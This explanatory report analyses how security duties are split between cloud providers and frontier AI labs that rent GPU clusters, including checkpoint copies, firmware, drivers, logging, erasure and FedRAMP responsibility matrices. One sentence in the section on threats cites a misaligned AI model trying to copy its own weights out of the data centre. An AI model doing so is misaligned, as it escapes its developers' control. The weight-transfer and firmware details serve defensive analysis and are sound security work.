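# Shared responsibility for security when frontier AI is trained on rented cloud infrastructure

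## Background: renting computers for a frontier training run

Shared responsibility is the cloud industry's term for the division of security work between a company that owns computers and the customer that rents them. The owner, or provider, publishes a shared-responsibility model, which states which security tasks it performs and which it leaves to the customer. The practice developed with the first public clouds, when a typical customer rented a few virtual machines to run a website. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now rent clusters of many thousands of processors under the same kind of statement. They store the trained model's weights on these clusters, and anyone who copies the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, can run it.

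Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, mostly rent their computing capacity from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Most of these providers are hyperscalers, the large general-purpose clouds. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company that specialises in renting out GPUs, the processors used to train AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia data-centre GPU, and that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of over a million.

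Google's and Meta's labs mostly use computers that their parent companies own. However, SpaceX, which runs its own AI lab, now rents part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Google is now both a customer of SpaceX and a provider to Anthropic.

### The layers of a rented cluster

The lowest layer is the facility, which includes the building and its power, cooling, locks and guards. It houses racks of servers, and each server commonly has eight GPUs. Every server, GPU and network card carries firmware, low-level software that is stored on the device and starts before any operating system does. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server's motherboard that lets an operator turn the machine on or off, rewrite its firmware and monitor it remotely. A data processing unit (DPU)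 is a network card with its own processor and operating system. Providers often use it to keep tenants, the customers who share their equipment, separate from one another. The network fabric connects the servers so that the GPUs can combine their results at every training step.

The next layers are software. The host operating system, usually Linux, runs the server. The GPU driver lets programs use the GPU. The container runtime starts containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run, and isolates them from the host machine. Kubernetes, an open-source system, decides which containers run on which machines and restarts those that fail. The training code, which the AI developer writes, runs on top of these layers.

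Storage, accounts and keys are separate from this stack but affect every layer of it. Storage holds the training data and saved copies of the model. Accounts and keys determine which people and programs can create machines, read storage or delete either one, so an intruder with the right key may not need to attack the stack itself.

Among these layers, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a comparison of common security standards with the way training clusters work by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, singles out the BMCs and the systems that manage firmware, the fabric and job scheduling. An intruder in any one of these can move across the whole cluster. The paper also notes that conventional data-centre defence concentrates on traffic entering or leaving the building, where a firewall can inspect it. Most traffic in a training cluster instead runs between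 the machines inside, at volumes that make inspection impractical and through fabrics with no place to perform it. The paper covers only data centres with a single owner and a single tenant. Renting also raises the question of who is responsible for securing each layer.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, counts exactly this among the urgent areas for improvement: weaknesses where the duty of defence is spread over several vendors and providers. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also a think tank.)

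### Where the weights sit, and how large they are

During a run, the weights are split across the memory of multiple GPUs, because no single GPU can hold a frontier model. Training on a large cluster is synchronous, meaning every machine must finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken part stalls the whole job. Meta's training of its Llama 3 models, on 16,000 accelerators, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days. To recover from such failures, developers save checkpoints outside GPU memory. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and whatever else the run needs to resume.

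MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes performance benchmarks, used Meta's figures to work out how often a cluster should save a checkpoint. Its rule of thumb is about twenty checkpoints between expected failures, so that a crash loses no more than 5% of the progress made between failures. That comes to 155 checkpoints a day for 16,000 accelerators, or one every 9.3 minutes, and 967 a day for 100,000 accelerators, or one every minute and a half. These are targets from a model of failure rates, and actual practice varies, but training runs on rented machines certainly produce many checkpoints. *Optimizing checkpoint bandwidth for LLM training*, from the storage vendor VAST Data, surveyed 40 large runs at AI cloud providers and counted more than 85,000 checkpoints, or over 2,000 per run.

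The size of each can be calculated from the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The GPUs compute with 16-bit versions of the parameters, at 2 bytes each, so the working weights of a model with one trillion parameters take 2 TB (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters after each step, needs much more room. With Adam, the usual choice, the run also keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy of every parameter and two running averages, one of recent gradients (the adjustments that the training data called for) and one of their squares. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total, including the working weights, at 14 bytes per parameter.

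| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | For one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit working weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

*LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on making checkpoints smaller, gives the same ratio, with a full checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) measured a checkpoint of a 166.7-billion-parameter model at 1,863 GiB, about 2 TB, or 12 bytes per parameter. Their software omits the 16-bit copy and rebuilds it from the master copy on loading. MLCommons gives a checkpoint size of 15 TB for the trillion-parameter model in its storage benchmark, of which 13.2 TB is optimiser state. Slides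 on the same benchmark from OpenSFS (2026), a file-system association, give 18 TB. For a trillion parameters, 14 TB is therefore a reasonable estimate, within a range of roughly 12 to 18 TB.

A thief who only wants to run the model needs far less than that. One copy of the weights is enough, because the running averages are useful mainly for continuing the training. The weights can also be stored in fewer bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a 4-bit format for its weights. At half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 TB, less than the 16-bit version of a model about a third its size.

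IAPS regards model weights as unusually defensible because terabytes of data are impossible to memorise and hard to move out unnoticed. The argument is sound, but it depends on someone monitoring or limiting outbound transfers. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, 2 TB takes about 27 minutes and a 14 TB checkpoint takes a little over three hours. At 100 megabits per second, the 2 TB would take almost two days. Size offers little protection inside the cluster, because one more copy need not stand out on a storage system that takes in a full checkpoint every few minutes.

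A checkpoint can be copied from several places. When Olmo-core, the Allen Institute for AI's training software, saves a checkpoint, each server first moves its share from the GPUs into host memory (the server's ordinary RAM) and then writes it to storage. TierCheck, a research prototype that Han and colleagues tested on models of up to 40 billion parameters, keeps frequent small updates in the server's own memory and in that of a neighbouring machine, and sends full copies to remote storage less often. MLCommons also allows for checkpoints to be written first to a local drive in each server. Backups add more copies, which may remain for months after the run ends.

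The Foundation for American Innovation describes a checkpoint as both a way to recover a training run and a portable copy of the model. Engineers who design checkpointing systems mostly focus on recovery. Keeping more copies in more places helps with recovery but makes the model harder to keep secret, especially when different companies administer those places.

### Four kinds of offering

Providers sell access to this stack in four main forms.

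With a bare-metal server, the customer gets a whole physical machine, with no provider-run virtualisation layer beneath its operating system. The customer administers everything from the host operating system up, and the provider is responsible for the building, the network and the hardware. AI developers like bare metal because it gives them the machine's full performance and control of the software. It also brings the customer's code closer to the firmware than any other form of rental does, on a machine that other customers may have rented before and will rent afterwards.

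Managed Kubernetes removes part of that work. The provider runs the software that schedules containers across machines, and the customer supplies the containers. Responsibility for the host operating system, the GPU driver and the container runtime varies between services, and a customer can easily assume that the provider is patching them.

On a managed machine-learning platform, the provider does even more of the work. The customer supplies code and data, and the service runs the training or the finished model on machines the customer never administers. The customer is responsible only for the code, the data and the permissions that determine which accounts can start a job and which storage that job can read. Overly broad permissions can still expose the model's weights, because any job that can read the checkpoint store can read the weights.

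A dedicated cluster is a group of machines, sometimes a whole site, that the provider reserves for one customer. Who runs which layer can still vary, since a dedicated cluster may come as bare metal or with managed Kubernetes on top. Reserving the machines removes the risk of attack by another tenant on the same hardware, but leaves the risks from the provider's staff, BMCs and management accounts. The largest developers are moving towards dedicated clusters and, in some cases, towards leasing data centres themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans* reports that Anthropic, until then a renter of cloud capacity, plans to lease its own data centres, with Google as guarantor for one in Louisiana. A developer that leases the building takes on tasks it previously left to its provider, from guarding the site to managing firmware.

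### "Of" the cloud and "in" the cloud

Amazon began renting storage and virtual machines to the public in 2006. Companies had already been placing their computers in other people's buildings, but usually under negotiated contracts. A public cloud sold one standard service to anybody with a credit card, so it needed a standard division of responsibility. The virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, offered a natural dividing line. Customers ran everything inside their virtual machines and had no access to the systems underneath, which the provider managed.

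The best-known formula for dividing this responsibility is the *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the facilities, hardware, networking, and software up to and including the host operating system and the virtualisation layer. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers the operating system inside the virtual machine, that system's updates, the applications, the firewall settings and the data.

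AWS then sorts security controls, the individual safeguards that an auditor would check, into three groups. Customers inherit some from AWS, such as the physical protection of the building. Others apply to both AWS and the customer in separate contexts. For example, AWS fixes flaws in the infrastructure, the customer fixes flaws in the guest operating system and applications, and each trains its own employees. A few are the customer's responsibility alone, such as keeping certain data within particular security zones. The division of responsibility also depends on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine must configure and patch it, while a customer of Amazon's S3 storage leaves the operating system and platform to AWS but is still responsible for the data, the choice of encryption and the permissions.

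The division between security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud fits virtual machines best, because the provider runs the hypervisor that forms the boundary between them. On bare metal, there is no such hypervisor, so the customer runs the host operating system and the boundary moves down to the firmware, where it is much harder to see and enforce.

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. AWS mostly uses it to mean who does a task, but a reader may take it to mean who is liable for the loss if nobody does the task or somebody does it badly, which depends on the contract and the law. Being responsible in either sense doesn't guarantee having the access, information and skill to do the task.

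If researchers find a flaw in the BMC firmware of a rented server, the provider is responsible for installing the update but may have to wait for the manufacturer to write it. The customer, whose weights are at risk, cannot install the update and usually cannot check whether anyone has. The contract determines who pays for a theft in the meantime, and it may well be the customer. Responsibility for the update, the ability to produce it, and the loss from a theft could therefore each fall on a different company. Part of the loss may fall on none of them. IAPS argues that private firms underinvest in security because they do not bear all the harm a breach does to society, including harm to national security and to competitors.

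### Who might want the weights

Stealing a trained model is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with an existing model. Both models are now old, but training still costs far more than generating text. Thiergart (2025), a co-lead of an industry task force, pointed out in the conference talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the safety training. The developer loses all say in who uses the model and for what.

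IAPS names China and Russia as the most likely sophisticated adversaries, with sabotage as a possible aim alongside theft. Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees also have motives to attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds the AI model itself as a form of insider threat that, if misaligned, might try to copy itself out of the data centre.

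After interviews with 32 experts, RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers a system can withstand, and these levels are now widely used in the field. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs. SL2 extends this to professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort, and SL3 to cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A system at SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations, the kind that the top nations can carry out more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. For these, Thiergart and colleagues envisage the equivalent of a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

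RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were completing SL2 and approaching SL3, and that some weights were still stored on researchers' laptops, though no lab had confirmed this. The task force behind the draft standard wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scheme to research know-how, which can leak in a short conversation, so protecting it depends less on who runs the computers.

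RAND addressed its measures to AI developers, which leaves open what a developer that rents its machines needs from its cloud provider. At SL1, renting helps, because the developer gets a professionally run data centre without having to build one. Higher levels require more from the provider. SL3 requires protection against insiders, who on a rented cluster include the provider's technicians and administrators. SL4 calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights, and RAND warns that such measures may change how data centres are set up. A tenant cannot install that hardware without the provider's help, so a developer that rents can reach a given level only if its provider also meets that level for the parts of the system it controls.

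## What providers' published terms assign to each side

Providers state which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's in documentation pages, help guides and, less often, contract terms. These texts are good evidence of what a provider promised on a given date, but they can't show that anyone does the promised work, and most give the customer no way to check.

Providers' published terms also differ in legal force. AWS (2026) said at a conference that it had written its limits on staff access into its service terms, which makes them binding. A provider can change a documentation page at short notice. CoreWeave's page on who manages what once promised to move customers off an operating system or driver version that had reached the end of its life. In the version of 3 December 2026, CoreWeave tells customers to ask its support team when the migration will happen and who will perform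 it. The largest AI developers presumably negotiate their own contracts, so the public terms are best read as the starting point for those negotiations.

### Where GPU clouds draw the line

CoreWeave divides the stack into eight layers, four for each side. The customer is responsible for the customer layer (legal and privacy duties), the application layer (its code), the access layer (permissions and network policies) and the data layer (classification, encryption and backups). CoreWeave is responsible for the platform layer (Kubernetes and the account system), the compute layer (operating system and hardware drivers), the network layer and the physical layer. In practice, CoreWeave handles everything up to a healthy node (a working server in the Kubernetes cluster), and the customer is responsible for whatever it runs there.

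Firewalls appear on both CoreWeave's list of responsibilities and the customer's, because CoreWeave filters traffic at the edge of its network and the customer writes the firewall rules inside its own cluster. Encryption appears only on the customer's list, although CoreWeave also encrypts stored data. In its formal terms, CoreWeave calls client-side data the client's "sole responsibility".

Crusoe, another neocloud, is more open about how much the two sides share. Its *Shared Responsibility Model* for managed Kubernetes assigns the infrastructure and control plane (the software that creates and manages the cluster) to Crusoe and the workloads to the customer. It divides the layers in between by component. On the worker nodes, which run the customer's containers, Crusoe builds the operating system image and the customer installs updates by replacing old nodes with new ones. Crusoe doesn't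 mention firmware, disk encryption or data erasure.

NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for partner cloud companies that offer Kubernetes, divides responsibilities among three parties. The operator is responsible for everything from the building up to the host operating system and the orchestration software. The tenant manages the application it develops, and the end user is responsible for the security of the application and the data it uses. The tenant's and end user's duties overlap, but this does no harm when a lab trains its own model, because the lab is both. Once the lab serves the model to outsiders, however, the data that the application uses includes the weights. Read literally, the document would then make the lab's customers responsible for the security of weights that they should never hold.

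Verda's *Shared Responsibility Model*, from a smaller GPU cloud, has separate columns for bare metal, virtual machines, serverless containers, finished software and managed model endpoints (ready-to-use models that Verda runs). A customer that rents a GPU instance configures the operating system, network, firewall, access and encryption, and makes its own backups. Verda secures the physical infrastructure, sets up the instance and provides a way to log in. A developer that moved from CoreWeave's Kubernetes service to such an instance would keep the same kind of GPU but take over maintaining the operating system from CoreWeave.

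### Firmware and the host on bare metal

Oracle's *Security Overview* makes bare-metal customers responsible for configuring and patching the operating system and everything above it. Oracle acknowledges that these customers can also modify any firmware on the machine, and that a malicious customer could leave malware in the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) or in a drive. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove it.

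Oracle's *Secure Compute* describes a dedicated hardware component that restarts the server, wipes its firmware, installs a known version and confirms the result. Oracle promises to do this before each new tenancy, for every type of instance. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a preventive approach, in which a security chip on each bare-metal server stops the main processors from updating firmware. A separate controller checks the BIOS and BMC firmware before it lets the processors start.

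OVHcloud, a French provider, publishes the most detailed bare-metal table of the group. Its *Shared responsibility for Dedicated Servers* makes the provider responsible for installing and configuring firmware, BIOS and BMC, and for guaranteeing the result. The table has lines for destroying data and removing customer configurations at the end of a rental, but none for restoring the firmware before the next customer arrives.

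Oracle's pages are also inconsistent. On one, Oracle tells customers that both sides are responsible for the infrastructure security of hardware and software. An almost identical sentence in Oracle's *Shared Security Model* mentions only software, and elsewhere Oracle takes full responsibility for protecting hardware. The first version is probably a drafting error, since a customer can't secure a data center it never enters, but it could still matter in a dispute over who should have prevented a firmware attack.

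Customers run Google's air-gapped appliance at their own sites without an internet connection. Google runs the appliance's administrative software directly on the physical servers (bare metal) and gives the customer credentials for the host operating system. In the documentation, Google warns of the "lack of a strong security boundary between your workloads and the OS". It therefore assumes that a customer's workload can reach the host, change its settings and break Google's software. The customer has to install the updates, protect the administrator credentials and keep the settings secure.

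This appliance isn't a rented GPU cluster, so the warning isn't evidence of a weakness in Google's cloud. But the same reasoning applies to any service that runs containers on physical machines without a hypervisor, including CoreWeave's Kubernetes clusters. CoreWeave gives each node to a single tenant and separates tenants' networks with DPUs, which the host doesn't control. A workload that took over its host would still have to get past the DPU to reach other tenants, but the DPU wouldn't protect what the same customer had in that machine's memory, including its share of the weights.

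### The operating system and the GPU driver

In managed Kubernetes, the provider usually prepares the patched operating system and the customer decides when to install it. AWS's *Best Practices for Security* describes this division for node groups in EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service. CoreWeave and Crusoe divide the work similarly. A node remains unprotected until it runs the patched system, and installing that system generally means restarting or replacing the node. Because one missing machine stalls a synchronous training run, the customer has a reason to delay installation.

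On some services, the provider makes that decision. On EKS Auto Mode, AWS patches the machines and replaces every node within 21 days. On Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google Cloud deploys updates automatically for customers enrolled in automatic upgrades, but customers are responsible for staying enrolled.

Responsibility for the GPU driver is less settled. CoreWeave maintains the driver and lets the customer choose a version. Crusoe lists GPU drivers as fully supported, but offers only best-effort help for driver problems "under specific workload patterns". It also lets customers change the driver version through an add-on, but they become responsible for the add-on once they have "significantly" modified its configuration, a threshold Crusoe doesn't define. A customer that pinned an old driver to keep a training run stable might not know who is responsible for a newly discovered flaw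 in it.

Google's statement for GKE covers firmware, the kernel and the node operating system but omits GPU drivers. Google Cloud lets customers choose between automatic and manual driver installation, and NVIDIA documents another option, in which its GPU Operator software manages the driver on GKE. On EKS, the ready-made NVIDIA images already contain a driver, so customers must turn off the GPU Operator's driver management, according to AWS's *Use EKS-optimized accelerated AMIs for GPU instances*. Responsibility for patching the driver can therefore depend on an option an engineer chose when setting up the cluster.

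Amazon is more precise about SageMaker HyperPod, its managed service for training clusters. The *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod AMI support policy* commits Amazon to patching five components of its machine images: the NVIDIA driver, the CUDA software for programming GPUs, the operating system kernel and two pieces of networking software. The container runtime isn't among them. Support lasts 12 months for a major version and six for a minor one. Existing clusters can keep running an expired image, but the customer is then responsible for any vulnerabilities. A customer that brings its own image must patch every component.

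HyperPod is a managed service, but customers also have to do some of the administration. Unless automatic patching is on, they have to run the update command, and AWS's *Updating the SageMaker HyperPod platform software* warns them to check for running jobs first, because the service won't move those jobs off the machines.

### The weights and the provider's staff

Most of these statements never mention model weights, which fall under customer data, in the same category as a sales database. One exception is Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, a blog post by one of the company's security advisers, which names weights and checkpoints. A customer that deploys its own model on rented infrastructure must secure the weights, while Oracle secures the hardware, the virtualisation layer and the network. The post presents this division as a practical way of thinking and has no contractual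 force.

Microsoft places weights in what it calls the AI platform layer and generally assigns security to whoever performs the task. When a company builds its own model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft provides the infrastructure and the customer secures the model. Responsibility is also clear when Microsoft hosts a ready-made model. It is less clear when a customer trains a new model through a managed platform, because the provider runs the machines and the customer produces the weights, so each performs part of the task.

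The providers differ more on whether their own employees can reach a customer's data. AWS states that nobody can log in to the servers behind EC2, its machine rental service, read the memory of a customer's instance, or access data on its encrypted network disks, called EBS volumes. Staff maintaining a server must use a limited set of audited commands, none of which can access customer data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the architecture in 2023 and, according to Amazon, affirmed all of AWS's security claims about it. This is better support than most such promises have, although reviewing a design is not the same as inspecting every server.

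According to CoreWeave's *Security & Compliance*, the company's employees sign non-disclosure agreements and can access customer data only "as needed for critical operations", a phrase that CoreWeave doesn't define. Google restricts and logs its administrators' access to GKE clusters through a service called Access Transparency. OVHcloud's customers can see a list of the physical work its technicians have done on a server, such as replacing a disk, according to OVHcloud's *Dedicated Server Security Specifications*.

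The table below combines these statements. "Blank" marks a task that a provider's statement does not assign, and "conflict" marks an inconsistency between statements or within one.

| Layer or task | Bare metal | Managed Kubernetes | Managed platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Provider. Conflict: on one page Oracle shares hardware security with the customer | Provider | Provider |
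| Firmware and BMC | Provider. Blank at OVHcloud for restoring firmware between customers | Provider at Google Cloud. Blank at CoreWeave and Crusoe | Provider, but only as part of "infrastructure" in general |
| Host operating system | Customer | Provider builds the image; customer usually decides when to install it | Provider builds the image; customer installs it unless automatic patching is on |
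| GPU driver | Customer | Conflict: Crusoe both supports it and shares it. Blank in the Google Cloud statement | Provider; customer for expired or custom images |
| Container runtime | Customer | Provider, mostly by implication | Blank in the AWS patching policy |
| Accounts and permissions | Provider runs the system; customer decides who has access | Same | Same |
| Encryption of stored data | Conflict: customer at Oracle, provider's hardware at AWS | Conflict: CoreWeave encrypts, but lists encryption under the customer | Provider; customer may control the key |
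| Log of who read stored data | Customer, on its own server | Customer for its own workloads; blank for the storage service | Blank |
| Access by provider's staff | Ruled out at AWS; under provider's control at OVHcloud | Logged at Google Cloud; allowed for "critical operations" at CoreWeave; blank at Crusoe | Blank |
| Erasure of storage media | Provider, after the rental ends | Blank at CoreWeave and Crusoe | Blank |
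| Model weights | Customer | Customer, as ordinary data | Conflict: both sides perform part of the task |

The managed-platform column has the least detail. AWS's *Configure security in Amazon SageMaker AI* covers SageMaker AI, the wider service that includes HyperPod. It tells customers that their responsibility depends on the service they use and refers them to separate pages on topics such as data protection and logging, but it doesn't divide the work by layer.

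### A checkpoint on bare metal

These assignments apply, for example, to a 2 TB checkpoint, which can hold the 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model. From the time the weights are in GPU memory, someone has to encrypt them, restrict who can read them, log each access and eventually erase every copy.

On a bare-metal server, the customer restricts and logs access to the weights in memory, because it controls every account on the operating system. Oracle lets customers turn on memory encryption for some bare-metal instances, but the AMD feature it uses protects only the main processor's memory, not the GPU's. None of the providers says who clears GPU memory when a rental ends, though the restart in Oracle's firmware process should empty it.

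Oracle expects the customer to encrypt each checkpoint before the server sends it to storage, which is called client-side encryption, and to manage the keys in Vault, Oracle's key service. The customer therefore does the encryption but depends on Oracle to guard the keys. On Amazon's bare-metal servers, separate hardware cards encrypt local drives and network disks, and AWS says that neither its operators nor the customer's code can read the keys.

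This kind of hardware encryption protects the data if someone steals a disk. It doesn't protect against an intruder with a valid administrator account, because the system decrypts the data for any authorised reader. The customer is responsible for keeping such intruders out and for recording what they do. OVHcloud logs activity on its control plane but leaves logging on the server itself to the customer. Copying the checkpoint from a local drive would therefore be recorded only if the customer kept server logs.

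The customer is also responsible for deleting the checkpoint. Deletion normally removes the file system's reference to a file and leaves the data on the disk until something overwrites it. The provider erases the disk only after the customer gives up the server, so remnants of a deleted checkpoint may stay there for the rest of the rental, with encryption as their main protection. At OVHcloud, an erasing robot then applies the "Purge" level of a US government standard, which is meant to prevent recovery even in a laboratory. If a drive doesn't support Purge, the robot uses "Clear", which protects against simpler recovery methods. OVHcloud provides a certificate of destruction on request.

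### The same checkpoint on managed Kubernetes

On CoreWeave's Kubernetes service, CoreWeave and the customer share responsibility for restricting access to the weights in memory. The customer decides who can use the node and which containers can run on it, while CoreWeave maintains the node's operating system. CoreWeave also installs CrowdStrike's security software by default, so the customer must trust CrowdStrike's code as well. CoreWeave does not state who is responsible for encrypting data in GPU memory. GKE offers this encryption, but the customer must enable it and install suitable drivers, according to Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes*.

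CoreWeave encrypts the checkpoint when it reaches storage, and the customer can supply the key for object storage. The storage service still does the encrypting, so a customer-supplied key has to pass through CoreWeave's systems. CoreWeave plans a limited release of an alternative, Remote Key Encryption, for the last quarter of 2026. The master key would stay in a vault that the customer already operates, and CoreWeave would use it to derive working keys that expire after a set time. If the customer revoked access, CoreWeave could not derive new working keys, but existing ones would presumably remain usable until they expired, so a short expiry time matters.

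The customer writes the policies on who can read the stored checkpoint, and CoreWeave's software enforces them. Those policies bind the customer's own accounts, but CoreWeave's exception for critical operations still applies to its staff. CoreWeave's division of responsibilities doesn't assign the logging of storage reads to either side. CoreWeave says it logs access to all its infrastructure, but doesn't say whether customers can see when an employee opened their data.

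The customer has to decide how long to keep each checkpoint and then delete it from every volume and backup. CoreWeave's statements don't cover what happens to the underlying disk space, but the equivalent table in OVHcloud's *Managed Kubernetes* does. OVHcloud destroys the customer's data at the end of the service, but the customer must destroy persistent volumes, the network disks that remain after any one container is gone. A training job would probably keep its checkpoints on those volumes, so a customer that closed its cluster and relied on OVHcloud to destroy the data could leave the weights behind.

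### The same checkpoint on a managed platform

On HyperPod, the customer's permissions determine who can start a job and so load the weights into memory. Amazon's promise that nobody can read an instance's memory concerns access from the server underneath, but a managed service also operates the instance itself. With EKS Auto Mode, for example, AWS says that customers delegate operational control of their instances to the service. Customers of such a service have to trust its software and whoever can change it, as well as the hardware.

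Amazon encrypts the disks attached to the cluster. Until August 2025, customers had to rely on keys HyperPod owned, according to AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod now supports customer managed KMS keys for EBS volumes*. They can now use keys they manage themselves in KMS, Amazon's key service. The customer then decides which accounts may use the key and can withdraw that permission, but Amazon still runs the service that stores it, as Oracle does with Vault.

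Responsibility for logging is harder to assign, because AWS's general statement for SageMaker AI doesn't specify who must record reads of a checkpoint. Erasure is complicated by software updates, each of which replaces the root volume, the disk that holds the operating system, so a checkpoint saved there would disappear from the cluster. A careful customer would keep its checkpoints on other storage and delete them from that storage.

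A customer can also erase data by having Amazon destroy the customer-managed key that encrypts it. This makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including remnants on disks the customer can't reach. The customer still has to trust Amazon to destroy the key, and has to find and separately delete any copy that a job wrote to another storage service under a different key.

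## Responsibility matrices in regulations and security standards

Each provider writes its shared-responsibility statement in its own words, so a customer comparing two statements first has to work out whether "platform" means the same thing in both. A responsibility matrix reduces this problem because it is based on a published standard. It has one row for each control and assigns that control to the provider, the customer or both. An auditor can then check the provider's rows.

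### Inheriting a control

The usual starting point in the United States is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, from NIST, the US government's standards institute. It groups controls into 20 families, such as access control and media protection, and many controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires enough storage for an organisation's logs but lets the organisation choose how long to keep them. The August 2025 update, Release 5.2.0, added to the control on fixing flaws.

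NIST describes three ways to implement a control. With a common control, somebody other than the system's owner implements, assesses and monitors it, and the owner inherits the protection. The locks and guards at a data centre are a typical example. A system-specific control is the owner's responsibility. A hybrid control has a common part and a system-specific part, and each party must implement, assess and monitor its own part. AWS divides controls in much the same way, into inherited, shared and customer-only controls.

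NIST warns that hybrid controls create risk if it is unclear who manages which part. Common controls can create a single point of failure, because one mistake affects everyone who inherits them. NIST also tells customers not to assume that an inherited control meets their needs just because it has the right identifier. They have to check which values the provider chose for the parameters the control leaves open. For example, if a provider keeps access logs for 30 days and a lab discovers a theft of its weights after 90 days, the logs of the theft will be gone, even though the provider implemented the control on log storage and the lab inherited it.

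### FedRAMP's matrix and its retirement

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, built these categories into its paperwork. Under its older rules, called Rev5, a provider described every control in a system security plan. In the template for the strictest baseline, FedRAMP's *Appendix A High*, providers must state where each control originates, so that readers know who must implement, manage and monitor it. FedRAMP placed the customer responsibility matrix in another appendix to the plan.

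Cloud.gov, a hosting service run by the US government, published a responsibility matrix for its website platform in *Release of Cloud.gov Pages Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2022). The spreadsheet marks each control in FedRAMP's Low baseline as Cloud.gov's responsibility, the customer's or shared, and includes guidance on which controls a customer can inherit in full and which only in part.

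The forms were less precise about shared controls. An older FedRAMP template gave providers seven checkboxes for a control's origin. "Configured by Customer" and "Provided by Customer" indicate what the customer does, but "Shared (Service Provider and Customer Responsibility)" doesn't specify what either party does. Providers had to describe the solution in a text field below, so customers depended on how carefully the provider filled it in.

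FedRAMP sometimes supplied the missing detail itself. The same template requires the system to disable inactive user accounts after 90 days and the provider to set the period for non-user accounts, such as device accounts. This properly divides the task, which would matter on a training cluster, where automated jobs usually read and write checkpoints through non-user accounts.

FedRAMP has retired the matrix as a standard form. It says its Consolidated Rules for 2026 took effect on 4 July. The audit firm Schellman reports that FedRAMP archived the templates for the security plan and the matrix with a warning to use them "with extreme caution", and now publishes a list of required information instead. In *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP says it is moving old materials to a separate page so that nobody mistakes them for current requirements. According to *Time for a Change*, by the law firm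 Crowell & Moring, FedRAMP will stop taking Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027 and plans to end existing Rev5 authorisations by 31 December 2028. Customers will probably keep seeing the old matrices until then.

FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require providers to publish a detailed list of their services and a link to secure configuration guidance. FedRAMP also gave the guide more weight by making it a certification rule; it was previously one of many security indicators. Engineers may find the guide more useful than a row marked "shared", because it lists the settings they need to change. But it has no obvious place for tasks that customers can't perform, such as restoring a server's firmware.

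The rules also introduce certification classes, which differ in how often a provider must recheck a requirement. Schellman gives the example of every few hours for Class D and every month for Class B. A customer that inherits a control can use this interval to judge how old the evidence might be. The rules are meant to benefit federal agencies, however. An AI lab benefits only if the certification covers the service it rents, and a provider may have certified its government regions but not the cluster where the lab trains.

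### Three controls on three kinds of rental

SP 800-53 has controls for erasing storage media before reuse, fixing known flaws and deciding which events to log. The table below applies NIST's categories to these controls, based on how providers' published terms typically assign the tasks.

| Control | Bare metal | Managed Kubernetes | Managed platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing equipment before reuse | Hybrid: provider erases drives after the rental; customer deletes files and keys during it | Hybrid: provider erases its machines; customer destroys network volumes | Mostly common: customer still deletes copies in other storage |
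| Fixing known flaws | Hybrid, divided by layer: provider updates firmware; customer updates the operating system and everything above it | Hybrid, divided by step: provider builds the patched image; customer usually installs it | Hybrid: provider patches its images; customer patches its own code and may have to start the update |
| Logging access to data | Hybrid: provider logs management actions; customer logs reads on the server | Hybrid: customer logs its own workloads; reads of stored checkpoints often unassigned | Unclear: reads of stored checkpoints often unassigned |

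A matrix could mark almost every cell in this table as "shared", and each control would lose something different.

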